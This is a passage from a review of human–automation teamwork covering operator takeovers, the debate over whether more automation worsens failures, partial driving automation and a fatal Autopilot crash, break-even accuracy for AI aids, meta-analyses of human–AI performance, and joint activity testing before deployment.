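| Paper or electronic procedure | An operator reads the containment pressure and reports it to the crew | The crew skips the step or explains the reading away |
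| Computer-based procedure | The screen displays the containment pressure beside the step | The display omits it, and the operator does not look at other screens |
| Management by consent | The operator compares the AI's choice with other readings before approving it | The approval screen displays only the AI's conclusion |
| Management by exception | The software tests for rising containment pressure and stops | Engineers left out the test, and the operator is busy elsewhere |
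| Language-model agent with an approval rule | The operator examines the suggested action | The system rates the operator's risk of error as low and does not ask, or the operator sees only the faulty reading |

An operator using paper procedures might also choose the wrong one if she relied on the same monitor. But she has to look around the control room to carry out the steps, and she may notice the rising water level on the way. With a computer-based procedure, she sees the listed readings sooner but has less reason to look for unlisted ones.

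A system like NuHF-Claw could accurately follow the wrong procedure. Its map of screens and buttons helps ensure that each action belongs to the chosen procedure, but not that the procedure suits the accident. Its estimate of human error would not reveal a broken radiation monitor either.

Adding people helps only if they use different evidence. Suppose one operator has an 80% chance of noticing the normal containment pressure, and a colleague independently has a 70% chance of noticing the water level. Both miss the error 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). If they both look only at the failed radiation monitor, neither can catch it.

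Automation can be better than people at this kind of check. Software can compare several sensors every second, and it doesn't skip comparisons when the workload is high. If the plant had three radiation monitors on the steam line, the software could use the middle reading, so one faulty monitor would not make the result wrong.

The speed at which software carries out procedure steps can help or harm. Suppose the containment check is the sixth step, and each step takes a crew 30 seconds and the software five. The crew would finish the check after three minutes, and the software after 30 seconds. If the software stops there, it catches the error two and a half minutes earlier. If it continues regardless, it will have completed 36 steps by the time the crew would have finished the sixth.

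An operator who stops the software at that point has to find out which valves and pumps it has already changed before she can start the right procedure. The steam generator continues to fill while she checks.

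## Taking back control when automation fails

A takeover is the return to direct control after automation fails or reaches its limits. An operator who has just stopped the wrong procedure and a driver whose car is drifting out of its lane are both taking over, and both have to work out what is happening, but the driver has far less time. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) warned that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator, whom designers typically leave responsible for abnormal conditions.

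### Four steps against the clock

In a takeover the operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose a response and carry it out. She succeeds if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to act ≤ time available

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and its automation fails to brake for a stopped lorry 150 metres ahead. If the driver needs three seconds to reorient herself and press the brake, the car covers 90 metres before it starts to slow. Stopping would take another 64 metres under hard braking (7 metres per second squared), but only 60 remain, so she hits the lorry at about 28 km/h. If she looks at her phone for one second longer, she hits it at about 79 km/h.

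A slow disturbance in a plant may give the crew ten minutes or more to respond. They can compare gauges and ask a colleague, and taking another minute to understand the fault may keep them from acting on the wrong one. A driver has much less time, so pausing even a second to think can be worse than responding imperfectly.

The steps can also overlap. An experienced driver may brake before she knows why the car has swerved, which works well on an empty road but could cause a collision if a lorry is close behind. Practice shortens the time it takes to choose a response and carry it out, so deskilling would lengthen it.

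Automation can hide a fault until operators have little time left to take over. For example, a tank might supply 4 litres a second to a process, with a controller that can feed in up to 10 litres a second to keep the level steady. A leak starts and grows by 1 litre a second every minute. The controller opens the feed valve further to compensate, so the level stays normal for six minutes. After that the feed can no longer keep up, and five minutes later the tank has lost 750 litres. If the process fails at that point, an operator who watches only the level has less than five minutes for the whole takeover, while one who watches the feed valve could have almost eleven.

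### The claim that more automation makes failures worse

Many human-factors researchers expect automation to improve routine work and to make takeovers harder, with both effects growing as the machine does more. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, illustrated it with software that helps surgeons find their way inside a patient's body. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate as long as it works, but should leave them worse off when it makes an error. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

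The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of these researchers helped to write. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means results improved with every step up in automation, −1 means they worsened with every step, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

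| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but the results of individual experiments were mixed. Five of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown found that it got worse with more automation. Workload decreased in six experiments, did not change in four and increased in two.

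The correlations also do not measure how large the effects were. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, the researchers treated one condition as better than another only if the difference was statistically significant. An experiment comparing two degrees of automation therefore scored +1 or −1 for any significant difference, even a tiny one, and 0 for a large difference if the experiment was too small to confirm it.

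The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation that also helped to select an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, possibly because people who choose actions themselves keep a better understanding of the process. The researchers concluded that if takeovers are a serious concern, operators should keep some role in deciding and acting. This is sensible advice, but the −0.90 comes from the only two experiments that measured performance after a breakdown.

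### A test with licensed nuclear crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear plant crews. The crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant, and carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation.

Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system that took about half an hour. One valve stuck open, which the crew could deal with by closing a second valve in the same line, the block valve. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then set off the relief system again, and later an automatic reactor shutdown set it off a third time. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to stop the plant from losing coolant and cooling too fast.

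Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it had been predicted to fall. They found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. They advised designers to be careful about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Much of the argument since then has been about what failed, what the researchers measured, how many crews took part and whether results from students apply to professionals.

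### What counted as a failure

In the simulator, the relief valve failed while the procedure software kept working. Working software that helps a crew manage faults could easily improve their response to a stuck valve. Wickens and colleagues argue that a proper test would have removed the software without warning or made it give wrong information, such as an incorrect step.

In the study's defence, the crews did lose the software's help. The valve had not closed, so the conditions for the next step were not met and the software could not continue. To the operator, this is an automation failure whatever its technical cause. One of the study's harshest critics conceded in 2024 that many real automation failures are like this.

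In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Jamieson and Skraaning use three aviation events to argue against defining automation failure too narrowly. Their classification includes systemic failures, in which automation works as its designers intended but acts on false data or outside the conditions they planned for. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for example, a faulty sensor led an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly.

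The broader definition is reasonable, but it does not fully answer the objection. The experiment tested software that stops when something does not fit, such as a valve that has not closed. Its result is reassuring about that situation, where the halt gives the crew a reason to look for a problem. It offers no evidence about crews whose software recommends the wrong step and carries on, as in the steam-generator example, because nothing then prompts them to look.

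### What the researchers measured

The finding on situation awareness depends on a questionnaire that the crews filled in after each scenario. They rated how important plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also suspect that the answers partly reflected general knowledge of the plant.

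General knowledge of the plant cannot alone explain the result, because the same crews worked with every degree of automation and knew the plant equally well each time. However, more automated software may have made it clearer which readings mattered at each step, which would have raised the crews' scores even if they knew the current readings no better. The crews also answered after the scenario, when they had had time to work out what had gone wrong.

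The statistical evidence for the rise in awareness is moderate. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 slide deck by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports a p-value of 0.05 for the overall comparison of the four conditions, which is the usual threshold for significance. A separate test for a steady rise gave 0.01. Given the doubts about the questionnaire, this evidence is too weak to establish that automation improves awareness, but it does count against a large loss.

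The researchers can fairly complain of a double standard, because the 2014 meta-analysis counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor situation awareness even when nobody had asked the participants what they knew. Operators can follow wrong advice for other reasons, including a reasonable belief that the software is usually right.

The crews' opinions fitted the lumberjack effect better than their performance did. As automation increased, they reported more difficulty staying involved and poorer cooperation with the software. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight because they were the most direct evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the crews may simply have disliked unfamiliar software. The ratings and the performance results could both be accurate, since people can find a system hard to work with and still compensate by trying harder,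 at least for the length of an experiment.

The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could test for a loss after a failure but not for the trade-off, which includes a gain when everything works.

### Whether eight crews were enough

With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. By the usual power formula, a comparison of two conditions in eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. That is a very large effect, and a smaller one could still matter in a nuclear plant.

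Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), their response to Wickens and colleagues. They acknowledged that statistical power may have been weak for response time and task performance, and added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The effects were still far from significant (p = 0.78 for response time and p = 0.70 for task performance).

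They estimated the power of this larger analysis at 94%. That largely resolves the concern about sample size if the effect is as large as they assumed, but the power to detect a smaller effect would be lower. The extra data also cannot fix the other problems. If a stuck valve is the wrong kind of failure to test, more scenarios with working software will not show what happens when the software is wrong.

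### From students to professionals

The meta-analysis is also weak because only four of its 18 experiments used participants who were not students, as Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in 2018 in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. In one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. In another, automation had no consistent effect on air traffic controllers on any measure. In a third, airline pilots did better with more automation in routine use, but the experiment contributed no result on performance after a breakdown.

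Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked studies of professionals in realistic settings. It found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but it included so few studies of experts that it was very unlikely to detect such an effect.

Professionals might cope better because they know the process well enough to understand a fault quickly, and because colleagues share the work. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power and operators intervened when systems failed. Observers looked for moments when the operators had lost track of what the plant was doing, and found 17 probable cases and 127 in which they had not. After studying those cases more closely, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. But the experiment was exploratory and used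 a high degree of automation throughout, so it cannot show whether the operators would have performed better with less automation.

The same slides describe an earlier procedure experiment at a French simulator, where automation made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on workload, awareness or performance during failures. This is weak evidence that automation has no drawbacks, because the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the software. The published statistics imply there were only about six of them.

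Balfe et al. also studied a complex control environment in *Impact of Automation*. Workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted phases, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. Consistency is valuable in a control room, but it does not necessarily mean better performance. A disruption to the work is also different from a failure of the automation.

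Defenders of the lumberjack effect point to accidents as evidence. A 2024 commentary cites a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, and attributes 58% of them to pilots who had lost track of what was happening. This shows that professionals lose track of automation, sometimes with fatal results. The list cannot show how often this happens, because it leaves out flights on which pilots took over successfully. It also does not compare more automated aircraft with less automated ones.

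The lumberjack effect is therefore fairly well supported for simple laboratory tasks but unsettled for trained crews. To settle it for crews, an experiment would have to give professionals a realistic aid that is usually right and occasionally wrong, and measure their performance in both cases.

### Making automation's activity visible

If operators take over late because they cannot see what the automation is doing, designers could show them. Researchers call this automation transparency, meaning that operators can directly observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals and current actions. In the leaking tank example, a display of the feed valve's position would reveal the fault while the level still looked normal.

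The benefits for component automation mentioned earlier come from the first two of the three nuclear simulator studies in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. The displays in those two studies showed what the automation was doing, including controllers, which hold a temperature or pressure steady; interlocks, which block actions in dangerous situations; and programs that switch groups of components on or off in sequence.

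In the third study, automation carried out the steps of a procedure and separate displays showed its activity, but the benefits did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning, who ran the studies, warn against assuming that transparency will help with automation that acts as an agent.

The difference may be due to the type of display, not only the type of automation. An operator who already watches a pump can see at a glance that a controller has changed its speed. If an agent has a separate display, she has to relate what it shows to the state of the plant. Procedure automation also changes many components in turn, so she may not have time to read a full account of its activity. The three studies cannot separate these explanations, because the automation and the display changed together.

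This matters for AI aids that choose or carry out procedure steps, because they resemble the automation in the third study more than the devices in the first two. An accurate list of everything the AI has done may not help operators take over faster. A short display of what it has changed and what it will do next might work better, but these studies did not compare the two.

### Drivers who supervise their cars

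Engineers divide driving automation into six levels, from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully automated). At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed in certain conditions while the driver watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. The system may not detect its own mistake, so the driver has to notice the problem without counting on a warning.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared partial automation with manual driving. Nineteen took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road ahead and to do other things, such as texting or using the radio.

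Across the studies, drivers' mental workload did not differ significantly with and without automation. Researchers measured workload with questionnaires, bodily signals such as heart rate, and a test in which drivers respond to a light, sound or vibration every few seconds. Some found that automation reduced workload, others found no change, and one team found an increase, which it attributed to the strain of supervising the system for a long time.

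The driving evidence only partly supports the lumberjack effect, which predicts a lower workload. Drivers' attention moved away from the road, but the studies found no overall drop in their effort. Some drivers may have put the effort they saved on driving into using their phones.

Vasta and Biondi left out studies in which only the automated condition included a side task, which would have made the comparison unfair. But they counted glances at the instrument panel as looking away from driving, and a driver may look there to check that the automation is still on. So some of the extra glances could have been part of supervising the car.

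The meta-analysis shows that drivers are more often in a position to notice a problem late. It does not show how much later they respond, because it excluded studies that looked only at transitions of control and so does not give takeover times. A driver who looks up before the automation fails loses no time, but if the driver looks up a second after it fails, a car at motorway speed has already travelled 30 metres.

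Takeover experiments may also miss the kinds of failure that matter most on the road. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 driving studies in 2024 and found only two that tested a systemic failure. Many of the studies used similar takeover scenarios. Drivers who have already had several sudden failures during an experiment also have good reason to expect another, unlike drivers whose cars have worked well for months.

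### A crash in Mountain View

US crash investigations have found that some drivers did not take over at all before crashing. In March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling along a motorway in Mountain View, California, while Autopilot, its partial automation system, controlled the steering and speed. About six seconds before the crash, the car began to move left out of its lane. It entered the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit, accelerated from about 62 to 71 miles an hour, and hit the barrier at the end, killing the driver.

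The NTSB, which investigated the crash, found no sign that he had braked or tried to steer away. The four steps help to show where the takeover failed:

| Step | What the driver needed to do | What the investigation found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | See or feel the car leaving its lane | The car gave no collision warning, and a game was active on his phone |
| Understand | Recognise that the space ahead was not a lane | No evidence that he got this far |
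| Choose | Decide to steer back or brake | No evidence of a decision |
| Act | Turn the wheel or press the brake | The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds |

The car was travelling at 28 to 32 metres a second and covered roughly 170 metres in those six seconds. A driver who noticed the movement at once and needed three seconds to respond would have had about three seconds left to steer back. One who looked up after four seconds would have had only two seconds to respond and steer back. Nobody can know whether this driver looked up at the end, but by then it would probably have been too late.

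The NTSB concluded that Autopilot steered into the wedge because of its limitations, and that the driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. A warning might have helped, but the collision-warning system did not respond to the barrier. A system that checked where he was looking could have prompted him earlier without having to detect the barrier.

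The driver had told his family that the car had veered towards the same barrier on earlier trips. Air traffic controllers use this kind of knowledge to decide when to watch a tool closely, but it could help the driver only if he was watching the road when he reached that spot.

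## Why the same AI behaviour helps in one domain and harms in another

Air traffic controllers and drivers can both learn where their automation tends to fail. When it fails, a controller has usually been watching the traffic already, while a driver may have been looking at a phone. An error that takes up a moment of the controller's attention can kill the driver. Whether an aid improves the joint performance of operator and machine depends on how often it is right, how much it helps when it is right, and how much harm it does when it is wrong. All three can change when the same kind of aid is used for different work.

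### The break-even point

Suppose an aid raises performance by an amount G when it is right and lowers it by L when it is wrong. If it is right in a proportion p of cases:

average effect = p × G − (1 − p) × L

The average effect is zero when p = L ÷ (G + L). The aid helps when the proportion is higher than this and does harm when it is lower.

In the Ohio State nurse experiment, the gains were 53 to 67% and the losses 96 to 120%. The break-even point is 59% for the largest gain and smallest loss, or 96 ÷ (67 + 96), and 69% for the smallest gain and largest loss.

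This calculation treats a loss in performance as no more serious than an equal gain. On a ward, wrongly reassuring a nurse about a collapsing patient may do far more harm than a correct prediction does good. If errors are counted as ten times as harmful, with G = 53 and L = 96, the break-even point rises to 960 ÷ 1,013, or 95%, so an aid that was right nine times in ten would do more harm than good.

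These numbers only illustrate the calculation, because they come from the AI's best and worst predictions, and most predictions would fall somewhere between. The break-even point depends only on the ratio of L to G, so it would stay the same if ordinary predictions had half the effect in both directions. But nobody has published that ratio for ordinary predictions.

Other researchers have estimated break-even points from people's performance with aids of differing accuracy. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies and found that people did better with a diagnostic aid than without one if it was right more than about 70% of the time. The aid's accuracy explained 41% of the variation in results, leaving more than half unexplained. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, on traffic alerts in the cockpit, puts the break-even point at around 75% and adds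 that people may keep depending on a less accurate aid even when they would do better to ignore it. Skitka's results with students in a simple flight simulator imply a break-even point of about 80%.

The threshold can also depend on which task the researchers score. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, an alarm system that missed some events improved monitoring even at only 68.75% reliability. But participants had to put more effort into dividing their attention, and their relative performance on another task suffered.

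### How good the operator already is

An operator who is nearly always right has little to gain from an aid and a lot to lose. Suppose she is right in a proportion s of cases without it, and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. When the two disagree and one of them is right, she switches to the aid's answer in a proportion f of cases, whichever of them is right. Then:

G = f × (1 − s)

L = f × s

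break-even proportion = L ÷ (G + L) = s

An AI aid helps an operator only if it is more accurate than she is. Following it more often increases the benefit or harm but does not make a harmful aid helpful.

The Swedish physicians and students who made diagnoses from images of children's eardrums fit this model well, because they followed bad advice about as readily as good advice. The AI still helped overall because it was right on 86% of the images, while they were right on 64% without it.

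An AI aid can help even if it is less accurate than the operator, provided she can recognise some of its bad advice. Suppose she is right 80% of the time alone and switches to correct advice twice as readily as to wrong advice. The accuracy the aid needs to break even then falls from 80% to 67%.

An operator's experience does not always predict whether the AI will help. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the experienced endoscopists gained nothing from the highlighting boxes, even though they started with a lower detection rate than their less experienced colleagues.

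### Whether operator and AI fail on the same cases

Suppose an operator and an aid each get 80 of 100 cases right. If they make the same 20 errors, the aid changes nothing. If none of their errors overlap, the aid could correct the operator in 20 cases and mislead her in another 20. She could then get anywhere from 60 to 100 cases right, depending on which advice she takes.

The nurses in the Ohio State experiment were at a disadvantage because the algorithm performed poorly on some cases that they handled easily alone. Different errors can also be an advantage. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which found that AI and doctors make different mistakes and that combining the two gave the most accurate diagnoses.

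An aid is well suited to spatial disorientation because the aircraft's sensors remain reliable when the pilot's inner ear misleads her. The aid is therefore most likely to be right just when she is wrong. In the steam-generator example, the aid depends on the same failed radiation monitor as the crew, so it does not protect them from that monitor's error.

### How common the danger is

An aid can have the same overall accuracy in two places and still make more serious errors in one of them. The aid from the earlier alarm calculation, with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, is right 95% of the time however common the danger is, but the mixture of errors changes:

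| In 10,000 cases | General ward, 1% dangerous | Intensive care, 20% dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alerts | 495 | 400 |
| Missed dangers | 5 | 100 |
| Average cost of an error, if a false alert costs 1 and a miss costs 50 | 1.5 | 10.8 |

The harm attributed to a miss here rests on the assumption that the nurse would have noticed the danger if she had not been relying on the aid. G also rises in intensive care, where there are more real dangers to catch, so the break-even point could move either way. A hospital cannot work out the direction from the aid's overall accuracy.

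Whether false alarms or misses do more damage can also depend on the task. Students watching a difficult gauge did worse with an aid that gave many false alarms than with one that had the same number of misses instead. But in the experiments in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots watching for traffic conflicts performed better with alerts that had about four false alarms for every miss than with alerts that had equal numbers of each.

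### Whether there is time to check

Checking can turn a dangerous error into a short delay, but the delay has a cost even when the aid is right. Take the nurse figures again, with G = 53 and L = 96, which give a break-even point of 64%. Suppose the operator checks every output, each check costs an amount k, and checking catches three-quarters of the wrong outputs:

G with checking = 53 − k

L with checking = 96 × 0.25 + k

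The break-even point falls to 38% if k is 5 and rises to 83% if k is 40. For a plant engineer with ten minutes to spare, k is probably closer to 5, and for a pilot on final approach it may be closer to 40.

In four laboratory experiments in 2014, Manzey and colleagues used a simulated chemical plant to test the value of checking alarms. Participants ignored many alarms when most were false and they could not verify them. They ignored far fewer when they could verify them, even if verifying took more effort, but a heavier workload on their other task led them to ignore alarms again. The same alarm system can therefore work well on a quiet shift and badly on a busy one within the same domain.

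### How quickly errors show

Operators learn only from the errors they notice, and in some work they notice few. An endoscopist may never hear about a polyp that she and the software both missed, so years of experience may teach her little about when the software fails to mark one.

Work is not safer simply because its errors show sooner. When a car steers out of its lane, the error shows immediately but the driver may have almost no time to correct it, whereas a plant crew may still have time to recover from a leak that automation has hidden for several minutes.

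### Procedures and colleagues

A second check by someone using different evidence reduces L without relying on the operator who followed the wrong output. If a colleague catches three-quarters of the errors and the check has no downsides, the 95% threshold calculated above for very harmful errors falls to 82%. A nuclear crew reading steps aloud has this kind of check, but a driver or a nurse alone on a night shift does not.

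People may also work better with each other than with an aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants used an aid that gave a judgement and a level of certainty to help them detect a signal. They made poor use of the aid even when it was quite sensitive, whereas pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently. A hospital that replaces a second nurse with an equally accurate aid may therefore lose some of the nurse's benefit.

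Introducing the aid can itself change this condition. If managers cut staff because they expect the aid to help, it must be more accurate to do as much good as harm.

### One behaviour in four kinds of work

The table compares highlighting, recommending and acting across domains. Each entry is marked as an experimental result or an inference.

| Work | Highlighting | Recommending | Acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
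| Clinical | Boxes on live video raise detection, mostly of small growths (experiment) | Correct risk scores improve nurses' judgement, and misleading ones worsen it by more (experiment) | A ventilator that adjusts itself could hide a patient's decline by compensating for it (inference) |
| Aviation | Cues help people find expected targets but make them likelier to miss unexpected ones (experiment) | An arrow helps people reach targets in a flight simulator, while a ghost plane has no clear benefit (experiment) | Automatic avoidance reduces damage in busy scenarios, but supervisors know less about the situation (experiment) |
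| Driving | A marker on a pedestrian could help at night but draw attention from an unmarked cyclist (inference) | Wrong route advice should usually cost little if the driver can see that the road is closed (inference) | Drivers look away from the road more (experiment) and so probably take over later (inference) |
| Control rooms | Displaying the readings for each step improves performance, but operators notice less elsewhere (experiment) | A short list of recovery steps speeds up simple recoveries, with no clear benefit in an alarm flood (experiment) | Licensed crews showed no detectable loss when a valve stuck (experiment), but a wrong step that carries on would probably be harder to catch (inference) |

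A false highlight does little harm in colonoscopy because the endoscopist can inspect it in a second or two. In the military search and control-room experiments, the harm came from what people missed elsewhere, and checking the highlighted item would not reveal those misses.

The effect of an AI recommendation depends a lot on whether the operator has already formed her own view of the situation. A controller usually has, but a nurse opening the risk score of an unfamiliar patient has not. A driver directed down a closed road can check the recommendation most easily, because she can see that the road is closed.

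The nuclear procedure software and an automated car both act, but the most important difference between them is how much time they leave for recovery. The software stopped when the valve did not close, while a car that misreads a lane marking may carry on at full speed without warning.

Each experiment in the table compared people with different kinds of support within a single domain, so comparing domains by reading down a column requires inference, even where every entry in the column comes from an experiment.

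### Meta-analyses of people working with AI

Meta-analyses give a broader view by combining many experiments, but most of the tasks studied were neither real-time nor safety-critical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI to people working alone, and also to either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

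They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results), with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means one average is half a standard deviation higher. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers.

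| | 2024 analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 included AI alone |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect of explanations | Not significant | Larger gain over people alone |
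| Effect of dividing the work between person and AI | Not significant | Larger gains on both comparisons |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. That second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because chance favours whichever of the two scores higher. It also matters less where the AI cannot legally or safely work alone. A person may be there mainly for the rare case in which the AI fails badly, and an average over ordinary cases gives such failures little weight.

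In the 2024 analysis, people working with the AI did better than either alone when people were the better performers (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, though they did not test it directly, that people who are better at a task may also be better at deciding when to trust the AI. In the calculation above, this would mean following good advice more readily than bad.

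Neither average reliably predicts the effect in a particular ward or cockpit, because in both analyses more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments, not chance. *AutoAnalysis* also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it covers few of the alarms and scores that operators use today. In its human audits, Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

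Medical reviews report similar but less certain results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found positive results in 121 of 140 studies, but "positive" could mean better accuracy, faster work or user satisfaction. Only 36 of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI also measured the AI alone. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, AI raised pooled sensitivity from 66% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

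Full complementarity, where a clinician and an AI together do better than either alone, seems uncommon. Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found it less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians using a language model did not always do better than the model alone.

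In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% higher than those who saw it second. Earlier experiments found that seeing advice first can spread errors, but here the AI was accurate enough that its extra influence helped.

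*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to real-time work. Physicians with the copilot did not differ significantly from the AI alone (odds ratio 1.24, interval 0.45 to 3.44), but the interval is wide enough to include a large advantage for either.

### Separating the domain from everything else

A serious objection to any explanation based on the domain is that studies from different domains also differ in their participants, interfaces and measures. The nurse experiment tested mostly students, while the Polish colonoscopy study followed experienced endoscopists. The polyp trials also averaged over all the patients examined, so concluding that highlighting suits endoscopy and scoring does not suit nursing would mean comparing an average with the two extremes in the nurse figures.

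Results also vary widely within a single domain. Polyp-detection software raised the adenoma detection rate by more than 14 percentage points in one trial but brought no gain at Zhou's hospital. "Colonoscopy" is too broad a category to predict the effect from. A hospital would learn more from how its endoscopists perform unaided and what the software tends to miss.

Some evidence suggests that the task itself matters. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that, of seven factors, task type was most strongly associated with situation awareness. But different tasks usually involve different people and displays, which could also explain the association.

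An experiment described in the 2024 analysis comes closest to isolating the effect of the domain. It used the same design, interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy for three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

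People would have reached 88% accuracy on the reviews and 95% on the birds if their errors had been independent of the AI's and they had chosen correctly whenever their own judgement or the AI's was right. They came much closer to this limit with the birds, perhaps because they could see for themselves when the AI was wrong. Neither task was real-time or dangerous, and the effect of people's skill cannot be separated from the effects of other differences between reviews and birds in this experiment.

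Even with so much held constant, which task gained more from combining people and AI depends on the baseline. Compared with people alone, people using the AI were 14 points more accurate on the reviews and 9 points more accurate on the birds. Compared with the AI alone, they were 4 points less accurate on the reviews and 17 points more accurate on the birds.

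## Testing operators and AI together before deployment

The experiment on hotel reviews and birds illustrates that a buyer cannot predict how well operators and AI will perform together from the algorithm's accuracy alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) criticises the field for judging AI mainly by how well it performs by itself. Testing operators and AI together tells a buyer more, but an average score can still hide serious harm.

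### How an average conceals the danger

Suppose an AI aid is right in 95 of 100 cases. Operators score 80 out of 100 on every case without the aid. With the aid, they score 82 when it is right and 50 when it is wrong.

| | Cases | Score without the aid | Score with the aid | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid right | 95 | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| Aid wrong | 5 | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| All cases | 100 | 80 | 80.4 | +0.4 |

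Suppose an operator who scores below 60 acts too late to prevent harm. The operators then act in time in every case without the aid, but too late in five cases with it. The algorithm's 95% accuracy and the slight rise in the average team score don't reveal these late actions, so both figures still favour buying the aid.

A small test could miss the problem. If the testers draw 20 of the 100 cases at random, there is a 32% chance that the sample will include none of the five bad ones.

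### Joint activity testing

The Ohio State engineers who ran the nurse experiment have been developing a method for finding such losses since 2020. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as measuring how well people and machine perform together as the work gets harder. The test has four steps:

1. The testers choose realistic cases and rank them by difficulty. In patient monitoring, a sudden collapse might be easy to recognise and a slow decline hard.
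2. They check how well the AI does on each case, and make sure that the set includes strong, mediocre and poor AI performance.
3. Operators work through the cases with and without the aid. Because people may remember a case, different operators should see it in each condition.
4. The testers report the results for each range of AI performance separately.

The second step needs care because cases that are easy for people can be hard for the AI, as in the nurse experiment. A test with only cases that are hard for both would miss the resulting harm.

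Testers plot joint performance against difficulty. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page promoting the method for commercial use, calls a system brittle if its performance collapses as conditions get harder. Suppose operators using aid A score 80 on easy cases, 75 on medium ones and 70 on hard ones, while operators using aid B score 90, 85 and 50. Both teams average 75, but the team using B is brittle, so A is the better choice for a plant where hard cases are expected.

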